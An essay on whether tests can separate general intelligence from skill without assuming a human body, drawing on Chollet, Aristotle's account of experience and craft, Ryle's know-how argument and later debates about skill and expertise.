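# Intelligence, skill and the human body: can a test measure general intelligence without assuming a human test-taker?

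## What is being separated, and why it is hard

Skill is how well a person, an animal or a machine can perform a particular task, such as chess or mental arithmetic. General intelligence is an ability that serves many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones, and psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about exactly what it is. In everyday use, the two are usually easy to tell apart. A waiter who can add up a long bill at a glance has a skill, but that alone doesn't show whether the waiter is intelligent.

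The first problem is whether anyone can tell intelligence apart from skill, since the usual evidence of intelligence is skilled performance. The second is whether a test can measure intelligence without assuming that the test-taker has a human body, with human eyes and hands, and had a human childhood. The second problem mattered little in practice when nearly all test-takers were human. It matters more now that chatbots can take the tests too. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, judge that chatbots already outperform most people on many IQ tests.

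### Four hard cases

A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, and nobody calls it intelligent. A person who could do the same might well earn the word. Pothos and Widdows call this a conundrum, and their way out is generality: intelligence implies some adaptability, and some transfer from one task to another, and the calculator has neither. Its arithmetic is skilled, and whatever intelligence is involved belongs to the people who worked out the procedures and designed the circuits. (The human case is less clear than it looks. Someone who could multiply and do nothing else would presumably get the same verdict as the calculator. An observer who calls a fast multiplier bright is guessing that other talents come along with the multiplying.)

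The mathematician Claude Shannon chose chess as a project for computers partly because people generally believed that playing it well took "thinking". In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he wrote that a machine that played well would force people either to admit that thinking can be mechanized or to narrow what they mean by the word. Shannon also described a machine that makes the second option tempting. It would play perfectly by looking up each move in a "dictionary" that lists every possible position with the correct move. Nobody could build it, because there are roughly 10^43 positions.

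Shannon's practical proposal was to have the computer look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula (a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, a pawn 1, with small deductions for weak pawns). The computer then chooses the move that leads to the best score if the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the computer. The numbers in the formula come from human chess lore, and a few are Shannon's own rough guesses. The same year, Shannon wrote in Scientific American that the machine's chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes.

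In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which could evaluate about 200 million positions per second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In the 1970s the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell had expected chess to require planning, perception, memory and several kinds of learning. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, replies that humans do need these abilities to play chess. A machine can take shortcuts, and according to Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, neither Deep Blue nor what its makers learned from building it carried over to anything except similar board games. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, suggests that it was the research team, with the help of a powerful computer, who really defeated Kasparov.

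An obvious complaint about this is that people raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. If a human beat the world chess champion, everyone would call that human highly intelligent. Chollet answers that the two inferences differ. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using some general capacity that would have served for many other things. We know this about people in advance, but not about a machine, which may have acquired its skill in a quite different way. I find no flaw in that answer as far as it goes, but it relies heavily on background knowledge about the player.

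Pigeons have found their way home over distances of more than 100 kilometres. A hiker who did that without map or compass would impress people, yet Pothos and Widdows say that nobody would call an individual pigeon intelligent for it, any more than they would a person for learning to walk or ride a bicycle. In their view, most members of a species have such competences by default, as a result of evolution, and any intelligence belongs to the species rather than the individual. Cycling is a poor example, since people didn't evolve to ride bicycles. Chollet observes that people are also slow to see intelligence in behaviour they can't relate to, such as the camouflage of an octopus, however complex and adaptable it is. The same prejudice may lead them to underrate the pigeon. Since the distance a pigeon flies home can't show whether it is intelligent, an experimenter would have to give it problems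 that its ancestors never met.

In the last case, an engineer works out the answer to an IQ item and writes the solution into a program, which then gets the item right. Chollet considers the program "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" that carry a written proof. In his view, the only intelligence at work belongs to the engineer, who could have done the same with a vast range of other problems.

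*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that picked out keywords to identify the type of question and then applied ready-made rules for that type. Given a row of numbers, for instance, it checked for the few kinds of sequence that test-writers like to use. Over twelve tests it averaged just over 96, where the human average is about 100, though its scores ran from 59 to 112.5 and people had to reformat most of the questions first. A small change in the wording of a question could make it fail. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) adds that the program was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester, and that it could pass tests that were new to it. Its rules covered types of question, so it was more than an answer key, but it was general only to about the extent that test-writers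 reuse the same types.

In each of these cases an observer can credit the clever part to a designer or to natural selection. That is harder to do with programs that learn. The Go program AlphaGo Zero received only the rules and a way to simulate play, and learned by playing against itself. A language model is a neural network (a program with many adjustable numbers) that engineers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and nobody writes their answers by hand. Chollet grants that a learning machine may be intelligent, but denies that learning from data proves it, because enough practice material can raise skill at one task without improving any other. He therefore proposes defining intelligence as efficiency in learning skills.

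Psychologists who build intelligence tests use the word "ability" for whatever lies behind performance across a range of tasks. A single impressive performance leaves open whether the test-taker has such an ability. Testers can't observe an ability directly, so they infer it from scores on many different tasks, assuming that the test-taker has not practised them. The 960-line program did not meet that assumption, because its programmer had prepared it for the tasks.

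### Where the human body enters a test

Embodiment means having a particular body, with its senses, ways of acting, needs and history. A test is anthropocentric if its makers take humans as the reference point, deliberately or not. Chollet argues that IQ tests are bound to be anthropocentric because they contain only tasks that humans can perform, as psychologists would have no use for any others, and because testers check them against things that humans value, such as success at school.

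Early test designers tried to remove advantages that had nothing to do with intelligence. Francis Galton had tried to measure intelligence through the senses, but Wilhelm Wundt objected that complex thought mattered more. In 1905 Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon produced the first standardized test, to identify children whose intelligence lagged behind their age. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) wanted to measure natural intelligence and disregard schooling, so the test required no reading or writing. During the First World War the US Army gave a verbal test, the Alpha, to recruits who were fluent in written English and a non-verbal test, the Beta, to the others. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, introduced in 1938, the test-taker picks the missing piece of an array of patterns. Psychologists called such tests "culture-fair" because they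 hoped that a Western education would no longer be an advantage.

A test can take the human body for granted, as well as culture. It can depend on the body through its content (what the items are about), its interface (how test-takers receive and answer the items) and its scale (whose performance sets the scores).

Binet's fourth item is a clear case of dependence through content. The examiner shows the child half a bar of chocolate and a little cube of white wood of about the same size, and watches whether the child, going by sight alone, eats the one and leaves the other. Passing takes an appetite and some acquaintance with chocolate. A creature that fed on something else, or on nothing, could fail without any lack of judgment, which was the faculty that Binet cared about most. (Binet admitted that one cannot test judgment in children under two, and settled for the first signs of coordination,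 attention and memory.)

The Army Beta illustrates the difficulty with interface. It required no reading. The men traced mazes, counted cubes in drawings and added the missing parts of pictures, and the examiners explained the tasks mostly by pantomime. But the men had to answer in pencil, with between 1 minute 45 seconds and 3 minutes for each of the seven parts, and one examiner recalled decades later that many of them had never held a pencil before. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought the procedure must have left most of them confused or frightened. Warne, Burton and colleagues (2019) disagree in *Stephen Jay Gould’s Analysis of the Army Beta Test*, pointing out that on average only about 5% of men scored zero on a given part. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because, as they acknowledge, it comes from a select group who were literate enough to take the written Alpha test as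 well, and those men had presumably all held pencils. Better evidence for their view is that men who failed the Alpha often did much better on the Beta. Some of that improvement may come from the tendency of very low scores to rise on a second try, but written English had very likely held the men back on the Alpha.

An examiner can sometimes change an item's interface without changing its purpose. Binet's first item tested whether a child's eyes or head followed a lighted match. If the child might be blind, the examiner could ring a bell instead. Binet thought such substitutions reasonable in principle. He reasoned that good senses could not matter as much as judgment, because Helen Keller was blind and deaf and very intelligent. Machines raise the same difficulty. Sanghi and Dowe's program could not process pictures, so for each picture question with *n* possible answers they gave it 1/*n*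 of a mark, the average result of guessing. Part of its IQ therefore depends on how they chose to score questions it could not see.

Scale is less visible, because it plays no part in the examination itself. The original IQ was mental age divided by actual age, times 100. A child of 12 who performs like a typical child of 10 gets 10/12 × 100, or 83, and one who performs like a typical child of 14 gets 117. Neither score means anything without a population of human children who grow up at roughly the same pace. Later versions compare people with others of their own age, which still requires a population. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the notion of an average for machines "ridiculous", because there is no natural group of machines to average over. A tester also can't judge how hard an item is by counting how many machines fail it, because a programmer can easily write one that fails the easy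 items and gets the hard ones right.

Test-makers can address one of these dependences without addressing the others. Raven's matrices contain almost nothing about human life, but the test-taker ordinarily has to see them, and the norms are based on people's scores.

### Why the two problems belong together

Pothos and Widdows suggest that thinking about embodiment can perhaps help to separate skill from intelligence. For some centuries, they argue, Western culture has treated work with the pen as intelligence and work with the hands as "mere" skill, a contrast distantly related to Aristotle's ranking of craft knowledge above experience. When a boiler broke, the person who could write down the problem and order the parts counted as more intelligent than the person who mended it. Written examinations built the same preference into testing, and chatbots have exposed the weakness of tests that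 rely on language. If this history is right, part of what people call the difference between intelligence and skill is only a difference between ways of using a body.

The alternative that Pothos and Widdows offer is less convincing. They propose that the key factor is the complexity of the task, whether it involves language, mathematics or manual labour. But they decline to call Deep Blue or the individual pigeon intelligent, even though championship chess and finding a way home over 100 kilometres are both complex. They explain the chess case by saying that the machine excels in a single domain, which is an appeal to generality rather than complexity.

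Chollet's point about chess players explains why a good score is evidence of intelligence in a person. We already know that people are born not knowing how to play chess or solve number puzzles, that they learn from a limited amount of practice, and that they use the same mind for everything else. If we can't assume the test-taker is human, we lose most of this reason to treat the score as evidence of intelligence. A tester facing an unfamiliar agent has to find out how it acquired its skill, or devise a test for which this doesn't matter.

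Pothos and Widdows would resist the first of these. They hold that it should not matter how an agent produces intelligent behaviour, how much knowledge is built in or how efficient it is, because bodies and histories differ too much for such comparisons. Suppose thousands of engineers kept adding rules to the IQ program until it covered most of what people do. Judging by breadth alone, Pothos and Widdows would have to take it seriously as a candidate (though they also ask for invention, self-awareness and a body). Chollet would still attribute the intelligence to the engineers, at least until the program coped with something none of them had foreseen.

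## Aristotle on experience, craft knowledge and the hand

In *Metaphysics* (about 350 BC), Aristotle distinguished people who know that a method works from people who know why it works. Both may do the job well, but he considered those who know why wiser. His distinction looks only partly like the modern one between skill and intelligence, because he was asking what a person understands, and hardly ever how quickly the person came to understand it.

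### From perception to wisdom

Aristotle starts with abilities that people share with other animals. All animals perceive, and some also remember what they perceived. He calls these more intelligent and better able to learn than animals without memory. He thinks an animal that can't hear can't be taught, so he classes the bee, which he took to be deaf, as intelligent but unteachable.

In human beings, many memories of the same thing add up to experience (*empeiria*), a practical grasp of how things go. Chollet uses "experience" differently, to mean the information a system receives while learning a task. Craft knowledge (*techne*, "art" in older translations) comes from *empeiria* when a person draws one general judgment from many experiences.

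In Aristotle's medical example, a healer with experience judges that a treatment helped Callias when he had a certain illness, and that it also helped Socrates and many other individual patients. A healer with craft knowledge judges that it helps everyone of a certain constitution who has that illness, such as phlegmatic people with burning fevers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne* points out that the patient's constitution helps to explain the fever and therefore the cure. Wisdom ranks above craft knowledge. It is knowledge of first causes and principles, and people pursue it for its own sake.

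Scholars disagree about what the experienced healer knows. *The Desire to Know*, a chapter on this part of *Metaphysics*, describes the ascent as a move from knowledge of individuals to knowledge of universals. Similarly, on a traditional reading of the medical example, the experienced healer knows a set of cases and no general rule. Such a healer can still treat someone new. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* entry imagines a patient called Polus who has the fever and the right constitution. The healer compares Polus with Socrates and Callias and prescribes the same drug, without putting the rule into words.

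Pieter Sjoerd Hasper and Joel Yurdin think this underrates experience. Elsewhere Aristotle treats general facts, such as that round wounds heal more slowly, as things people know by experience. On their reading, the healer already knows that the drug works for all phlegmatic patients with this fever, and lacks only the reason. This fits Aristotle's remark that people of experience know "that the thing is so, but do not know why", but it fits the example less well, because there he assigns the judgment about the whole class to craft.

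On either reading, the next ordinary patient gets the right drug, so a test that recorded only prescriptions couldn't distinguish experience from craft knowledge. The difference would show when something unusual happened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of housebuilding rules that prescribe binding bricks with straw when there is no straw. A builder who knows what the straw is for can look for a substitute, or judge that this wall will stand without it, while one who knows only the rule has to stop.

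Aristotle says that in practice, people with experience succeed more often than people who have theory without experience, because action deals with individuals. A physician cures Callias or Socrates, and cures "man" only incidentally, so a physician who knows the general truth but doesn't recognize the individual case will often fail. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle gives the example of someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light. That person will do less for anyone's health than someone who just knows that chicken is wholesome.

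### Cause, teaching and command

Aristotle gives three reasons for calling the person with craft knowledge wiser than the person with only experience. First, the wiser person knows the cause. Second, the wiser person can teach, which people with only experience cannot do. Third, in each trade the masterworkers, who direct the job, are wiser than the manual workers who carry it out. He adds in the next chapter that a wise man must give orders and not take them.

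Aristotle then compares manual workers to lifeless things, which act without knowing what they do, as fire burns. The only difference he mentions is that fire acts by nature and labourers through habit. The comparison fits a pocket calculator better than a bricklayer, because bricklayers have to acquire their habits, and one who notices that the mortar is too wet and waits is responding to the job in a way that fire doesn't. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle later argued that practice can be intelligent without a theory behind it.

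The ability to teach is attractive as a test because an examiner can observe it. Aristotle calls it a sign of knowledge, and by teaching he means telling people the causes of things, so an experienced worker whom apprentices merely copy would not qualify. But the test requires a teacher who has language and a pupil who can hear. A person can also produce the right words without understanding them. Aristotle noticed that young men can become good mathematicians, but that in physics or philosophy, whose first principles come from experience, they lack conviction and "merely use the proper language". Plato had already described a fuller examination in his *Charmides*, where, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Socrates proposes to judge a physician both on whether what he says is true and on whether what he does is right.

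### Craft, practical wisdom, intellect and cleverness

In Book VI of the *Ethics*, Aristotle divides these abilities more finely, listing five states in which the mind reaches truth: craft, scientific knowledge, practical wisdom (*phronesis*), philosophic wisdom (*sophia*) and intellect (*nous*). None of them is general intelligence in the modern sense.

For Aristotle, craft is a capacity to make things, guided by true reasoning. Each craft has its own product, and a master builder's knowledge of causes doesn't help him treat fevers. Aristotle also remarks that someone who makes a mistake on purpose is a better craftsman than someone who can't help it, though in practical wisdom the deliberate mistake is worse. The remark about craft matters for testing because a craftsman can choose to perform below his ability.

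Aristotle does distinguish being good at one thing from being wise in general. He says that when people call the sculptor Phidias wise, they mean only that he excels at his art, but that they think some other people are wise without that restriction. He illustrates this with a line he attributes to Homer, about a man whom the gods made neither a digger nor a ploughman "nor wise in anything else". But he defines this general wisdom as knowledge of the highest objects in the universe, combining intellect with scientific proof, which makes it a poor ancestor of general intelligence. He says that Thales and Anaxagoras had such wisdom, although people thought them ignorant of their own advantage.

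Intellect, or *nous*, grasps the first principles, which proofs start from but cannot establish. Aristotle uses the same word for the ability to recognize the particular fact on which a practical decision depends. People think of this ability as a natural gift that comes at a certain age. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Aristotle gives the name *nous* to the state of knowing first principles but doesn't claim that people learn them by exercising a capacity called *nous*.

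Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is the ability to deliberate well about what makes a whole life go well. It takes years to acquire because it depends on familiarity with particulars, and it also depends on what sort of creature is deliberating. Aristotle says that what is healthy differs for humans and fish, whereas what is white or straight is the same for both. For this reason, people credit even some animals with practical wisdom if they show foresight about their own lives. When Aristotle calls bees "intelligent", he uses *phronimos*, the adjective for *phronesis*, so he is probably saying that a bee looks after its own affairs sensibly. This gives a tester no common scale for bees and people. Yet he also uses the superlative of *phronimos* to call humans the most intelligent of animals, and that comparison needs a common scale.

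Cleverness is the closest thing in Book VI to an all-purpose ability. It is the power to do whatever leads to one's goal, and to reach it. Aristotle calls it praiseworthy if the goal is noble and "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness but also good character, because in his view a bad person is mistaken about which goals are worth having. Most modern testers would be content to measure cleverness without measuring character.

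### Fast learners and people who know why

Aristotle ranks the masterworker above the manual worker for knowing causes, while Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning skills. These standards can disagree, although Aristotle's manual worker can look like a program that performs well and understands nothing, and his masterworker like an intelligent agent. Suppose one healer works out after three patients that a certain drug cures a certain fever, but never learns why. Another needs three hundred patients, but by the end knows the cause. If they started with the same knowledge, Chollet's definition favours the first healer, at least for this one skill, while Aristotle's ranking favours the second.

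Aristotle does not treat slow learning as a defect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that he considers the best kinds of knowledge to be stable conditions, hard to acquire and hard to lose, which come from long instruction or research. Such knowledge is an achievement, whereas Chollet defines intelligence as the rate at which one achieves things. Aristotle's view of the bee is also hard to reconcile with Chollet's definition. He calls the bee intelligent even though nobody can teach it, and such an animal would do badly on most measures of learning. He does, however, link intelligence with aptness to learn in animals that remember.

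Aristotle and Chollet are both interested in cases the rule doesn't prepare anyone for. The builder who knows why the straw is there can cope when it runs out, and Chollet looks for the ability to handle what nobody foresaw. Knowing causes is one way to gain that ability, but it isn't the same as having it, and Aristotle values the knowledge even when it has no use.

A better candidate is quick wit, to which Aristotle, in *Posterior Analytics*, gives one very short chapter. He defines it as a faculty of hitting upon the "middle term" instantaneously. The middle term is the link that connects two things in an argument. Someone notices that the bright side of the moon always faces the sun, and at once grasps the reason, which is that the moon gets its light from the sun. Set out formally:

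- whatever gets its light from the sun has its bright side towards the sun;
- the moon gets its light from the sun;
- so the moon has its bright side towards the sun.

"Gets its light from the sun" is the middle term, which appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. Here it also states the cause, though not every middle term does. We can correctly infer that planets are near from the fact that they don't twinkle, but in Aristotle's view they don't twinkle because they are near. In his other examples, which are social, a quick-witted person sees somebody talking to a rich man and guesses that he is borrowing money, or realizes that two people are friends because they have an enemy in common.

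This definition is closer to Chollet's because it includes speed and because the same talent serves for astronomy, money and friendship. But the quick-witted person explains a single fact rather than acquiring a skill. Aristotle's "instantaneously" also refers to time, while Chollet's efficiency is about how much a learner achieves with a given amount of information and prior knowledge. The man who guesses that a loan is under discussion already knows a lot about rich men and their visitors, and Chollet would want to allow for that before giving him credit.

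Aristotle also did not think very highly of quickness. In the *Ethics*, where the same Greek word (*anchinoia*) is translated as "readiness of mind", he calls it a sort of skill in conjecture and separates it from good deliberation. He says conjecture is fast and involves no reasoning, whereas deliberation takes a long time, and he cites the advice to deliberate slowly and then act quickly on the result. He concedes little more to speed than that one person may reach the right decision sooner than another, and that good deliberation includes the right timing.

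### Anaxagoras and the hand

Anaxagoras, in the fifth century BC, held that humans are the most intelligent animals because they have hands. Aristotle reports this claim in *On the Parts of Animals*, without giving Anaxagoras's reasons, and argues the reverse, that humans have hands because they are the most intelligent.

Aristotle argues that hands are instruments, and that nature, like a prudent person, gives each instrument to the animal that can use it. It is better to give a flute to someone who already plays than to teach someone to play because he owns a flute, since one should add the lesser thing, the flute, to the greater, the skill. Because nature always does the best that is possible, he concludes that intelligence must be the reason for the hands.

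Nearly all of Aristotle's argument depends on his premise about nature. Without it he has only the flute example, which doesn't help him much, since every flute-player must once have held a flute without being able to play it. Anaxagoras could say the same of hands. Observing humans can't settle which of them is right, because on both views hands and intelligence go together. An intelligent animal with nothing like a hand would be awkward for both views, and anyone who held either one would be inclined to underrate its intelligence.

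Aristotle says that other animals have a single means of defence and can never take it off, as if they had to sleep with their sandals on. The human hand can be a talon, a hoof or a horn at will, and also a spear or a sword, because it can grasp all of them. He attributes this ability to fingers that spread and close and a short, strong thumb that presses against them from the other side. He therefore considers the hand many instruments in one, or "an instrument for further instruments", and says nature gave it to the animal "most capable of acquiring the most varied handicrafts".

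That phrase brings Aristotle closer to Chollet than anything in his discussion of craft and experience. For Aristotle, the intelligent animal is the one that can learn the widest range of skills. He is speaking of whole species and doesn't ask how much practice each skill takes, but breadth of possible learning is half of what Chollet wants. Aristotle doesn't consider speed here, though he does in the chapter on quick wit.

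In *On the Soul*, Aristotle also compares the mind to the hand. He says that when someone thinks of a stone, only its form is in the soul, not the stone itself. He therefore likens the soul to the hand, calling the hand "a tool of tools" and the mind "the form of forms". The hand can take up any tool because it isn't a fixed tool itself, and the mind can similarly take on the form of anything it can know. The analogy is only about versatility and leaves open whether a mind needs a hand.

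Aristotle comes much closer to Anaxagoras in an earlier chapter of *On the Soul* (II.9), where he says that humans are the most intelligent animals because they have the most exact sense of touch. He also says that people with soft flesh have better natural gifts of mind than people with hard flesh. This is strictly consistent with his view that intelligence comes before the hand. We perceive differences between things by touch but mostly use the hand to act on them, so intelligence could depend on fine touch and still come before the hand. But the appeal to touch greatly weakens the flute argument, because a bodily advantage now explains the intelligence. Just before the argument about hands, Aristotle also explains the lower intelligence of children and other animals by their bodily proportions, which he thought hampered the movements of the soul. The physiology is obsolete, but it shows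 that he thought intelligence depends partly on the body, even though he denied that hands make humans intelligent.

People still cite Aristotle in arguments about embodiment. In *Can AI think*, Leack reads both Plato and Aristotle as holding that thinking requires a body, and suggests that AI may therefore not think as humans do. The chapter on touch gives this reading some support. But Leack also reports that Aristotle described an active intellect that is immaterial and goes beyond bodily perception, so it is unclear how far he supports the claim that thinking requires a body.

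### Masters, labourers and free men

Greek writers linked experience and craft knowledge to social standing before Aristotle ranked them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Xenophon, a generation older than Aristotle, contrasted farming and war, the arts fit for a gentleman, with "illiberal" arts that confine a man to the workshop and narrow his interests to his own welfare. In Plato's *Laws*, a slave doctor works from experience and cannot explain his treatments, while the doctor of free men explains the illness to his patients. The slave doctor laughs at the other doctor for trying to turn his patients into doctors.

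Aristotle similarly calls the masterworkers "more honourable" as well as wiser. He says that people admired the inventors of arts for recreation more than those who invented arts for the necessities of life, and that the mathematical arts began in Egypt because the priests there had leisure. He calls philosophy the only free science because it exists for its own sake, as a free man does.

Some of Aristotle's three marks of wisdom are more open than others to the suspicion that they reflect social rank. A person of any rank can know the cause, at least in principle, but the person giving orders may not know it. A hired digger might understand exactly why a foundation must go below the frost, while the foreman has only learned to repeat the instruction. The digger would be wiser by the standard of causes, and the foreman by the standard of command. Aristotle doesn't discuss such a case, apparently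 because he assumes that the person in charge is the one who knows, and to that extent his ranking does reflect social position.

In Aristotle's defence, much of the chapter reports what "we think" and "we suppose" about wise people, so some of the snobbery may be his audience's. But he then uses these opinions to test what wisdom is, so he must accept them at least in part. A stronger defence is that he doesn't simply rank thinking above manual work. He records without objection that people called Phidias, who worked in stone, wise. The physicians in his examples treat actual bodies, and he admits that those with experience often treat them better.

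Pothos and Widdows link the preference for written examinations to an older belief that word and reason set humans apart, and they count Aristotle among the sources of that belief. His texts support the part about reason. But he asked for the ability to explain and teach, which a master builder could have shown on the building site without writing anything down.

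## Whether skill is itself a form of intelligence

Aristotle ranked the masterworker above the labourer because the masterworker knows why the method works. But the philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought the intelligence of a piece of work could be found only in the work itself. If Ryle was right, a tester who tries to measure intelligence separately from skill may be trying to measure something that doesn't exist.

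Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the doctrine that practical activity is never intelligent in itself, but only when an inner act of thinking guides it. He later called this doctrine the "intellectualist legend". He distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. In his example, a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all but still plays stupidly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Ryle concluded that no set of facts would make the opponent a clever player.

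### The regress

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, gave what he considered the crucial objection to the legend. It goes step by step:

1. Suppose that people act intelligently only if they first consider, intelligently, some rule or fact about how to act.
2. Considering a rule is itself something people do, and they can do it well or stupidly.
3. So, by the same supposition, to consider the rule intelligently they must first consider how to consider it.
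4. That earlier act needs another before it, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin.

People do act intelligently, so intelligent action cannot always depend on consulting a maxim first. Ryle gives the example of a man about to swim out to save someone from drowning. If he had to consult a maxim first, he would need good sense to pick the relevant one, rather than a recipe or a rule of logic. He would need good sense again to fit that general maxim to his situation.

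The standard reply is that people can use what they know without considering it first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* credits this to Carl Ginet, who pointed out that someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes quite automatically. That person is using the knowledge that doing so opens the door, and never puts it into words. If Ginet is right, the regress refutes only the theory that people must run over the facts before acting, and know-how may still consist in knowing facts. (Some scholars think the weaker conclusion was all Ryle wanted.)

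The reply doesn't explain the stupid chess player, who knows the facts but can't use them. Ryle would say that he lacks know-how. The philosopher Jason Stanley answers that if people need a further ability to use their knowledge of facts, they should also need one to use their know-how, so Ryle faces a regress too. Ryle can best avoid this by treating know-how as a disposition, a standing tendency to act well, which a person doesn't need to apply. His opponents later borrowed much the same idea.

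### Habit and intelligent capacity

Ryle held that a performance can be reliable without being intelligent. A good clock keeps time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but he gave the credit to the people who made the clock and trained the seal. His example of a mere habit is arms drill, which an army recruit can do perfectly without thinking after enough repetition.

Ryle holds that drill "dispenses with intelligence" while training "enlarges it." A recruit who learns to shoot and read maps gains an intelligent capacity. He learns what counts as a mistake and how to correct it, and in time he can teach himself and improve on his instructions.

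A single performance may not show the difference. A clown trips and tumbles just as a clumsy man does, except that the clown does it on purpose, at the right moment and without getting hurt. For Ryle, the clown's skill is a disposition, not a hidden event behind the tumble, and a camera can't record it separately. To detect it, an observer would have to watch the clown several times, preferably with something changed, such as a wet floor. By this standard, Sanghi and Dowe's IQ program, which a small change of wording could defeat, looks more like the seal than the map-reader.

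### Know-how as knowledge of facts

In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) revived the view Ryle had attacked, that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. Much of the case for this view rests on grammar. Someone who knows where to find an Italian newspaper knows the answer to a question, and that answer is a fact. "Knows how to swim" seems to have the same structure. On this account, a person knows how to swim if there is a way of swimming that they know is a way they could swim. Critics reply that English may be a poor guide, because Russian, for instance, has a separate verb for this kind of know-how, which never introduces a question or a "that" clause.

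A more obvious difficulty is that an instructor can point to a swimmer and truthfully tell a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too," and the pupil can believe it, jump in and sink. Intellectualists usually answer that the pupil knows the right fact in the wrong way, by observation rather than under a "practical mode of presentation". Several critics find this obscure, or suspect that it presupposes know-how. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparison with a computer program, which breaks a task into operations that the machine can already perform. On her account, people who represent swimming practically have broken it down into things they are able to do. This is an improvement, but it means that nobody can know the fact in the practical way without having the ability, which leaves intellectualists and Ryle much less to disagree about.

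Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, moved even closer to Ryle. They define a skill as a disposition to form the knowledge needed to guide an action as the situation arises. Their evidence includes cricket, where the ball can travel at up to 160 km per hour. Advanced batsmen judge its path partly from the motion of the bowler's arm before the ball leaves the hand, and they do this better than novices. On this view, a skilled batsman quickly comes to know where each ball is going.

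The definition also separates skill from strength. If two people lift weights with the same technique, but one can manage 100 pounds and the other 150, Stanley and Williamson count them as equally skilled, since both know equally well how to grasp the bar and when to use full force. They agree with Ryle that skill is a disposition, but insist that knowledge of facts guides every skilled act. They escape a regress because a disposition need not itself be a skill, just as the fragility of a glass is not. Riley (2017), in *What skill is not*, objects that people can be firmly disposed against using a skill, and against forming the knowledge that goes with it, without losing the skill. An example might be a retired interrogator who has resolved never again to wonder whether anyone is lying. One could answer that the disposition is still there but blocked, as a glass is still fragile when packed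 in hard material, though Riley holds that no reply of this kind succeeds.

### Learning without remembering

The best-known evidence against intellectualism comes from a patient known as H.M., who had brain surgery for epilepsy and afterwards forgot events soon after they happened. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see it only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he never remembered having done the task before. Many neuroscientists concluded that the brain stores skills separately from facts. H.M.'s skill can hardly have consisted of facts if he kept it after forgetting them.

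Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, reply that H.M. received spoken instructions every time. They also cite an experiment in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools that nobody could work out how to use without being told. The patients got better at handling the tools from day to day, but only when someone explained the tools again each day. Stanley and Krakauer argue that the patients kept only "motor acuity", meaning smoother and less variable movement. They compare it to the way practice sharpens a person's eye for the angle of a line. They say it falls short of skill, because a skilled person must also choose the right action, which takes a growing stock of knowledge. Their example is the Fosbury flop, the backward high jump, which athletes had to learn about before they could refine it.

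This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks H.M. had a complete skill and no knowledge. It gives less support to the claim that skill is knowledge, because the part that improved from day to day is the part Stanley and Krakauer say is not knowledge. The daily instructions may also have told the patients little more than that they were supposed to trace a star, without teaching them how to trace it well. Stanley and Krakauer predict, but do not show, that healthy people would pull ahead of the patients by noticing, for instance, that a certain posture helps. The evidence best fits a mixed view, in which skill includes both knowledge and something that practice builds without knowledge.

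### Dreyfus and McDowell on experts

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, went further than Ryle. He held that experts at their best follow no rules and act on no reasons, but respond directly to what the situation calls for. *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* uses chess to describe how people reach this level in stages. The novice learns a point value for each piece, much like those in Shannon's formula, and a rule to exchange pieces whenever doing so gains points. Dreyfus remarks that a player who always obeys the rule will fall victim to an opponent who sacrifices a piece for a tactical advantage. With practice, the learner begins to recognize meaningful features of real positions, and the expert eventually just sees what to do. Dreyfus compared the rules to training wheels, because he thought experts stop using them altogether rather than continuing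 to follow them unconsciously.

According to Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, Dreyfus denied that such "absorbed coping" involves any mental representation of the goal. He liked to cite the basketball player Larry Bird, who said he had often passed the ball and realized it only a moment later. Dreyfus allowed that people monitor themselves when they are learning or when conditions are difficult. Some experiments support him, showing that experts can perform worse when they attend to each step of an action. But this shows only that one kind of attention interferes with performance. Stanley and Krakauer point out that athletes pay no less attention than novices during play and are more aware of their errors.

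Dreyfus aimed much of this at John McDowell, who holds that conceptual capacities are at work in perception and action, not only in reflection. McDowell replied that Dreyfus had too narrow an idea of reason, because he assumed that reason must stand back from a situation and bring it under a general rule. In McDowell's view, an expert may act without pausing to think and still act for a reason that applies only here and now. Stanley and Williamson similarly say Dreyfus commits a fallacy when he infers from the absence of general rules that there are no reasons. A surgeon, for example, can know that this vessel needs clamping now, even if no textbook covers the case.

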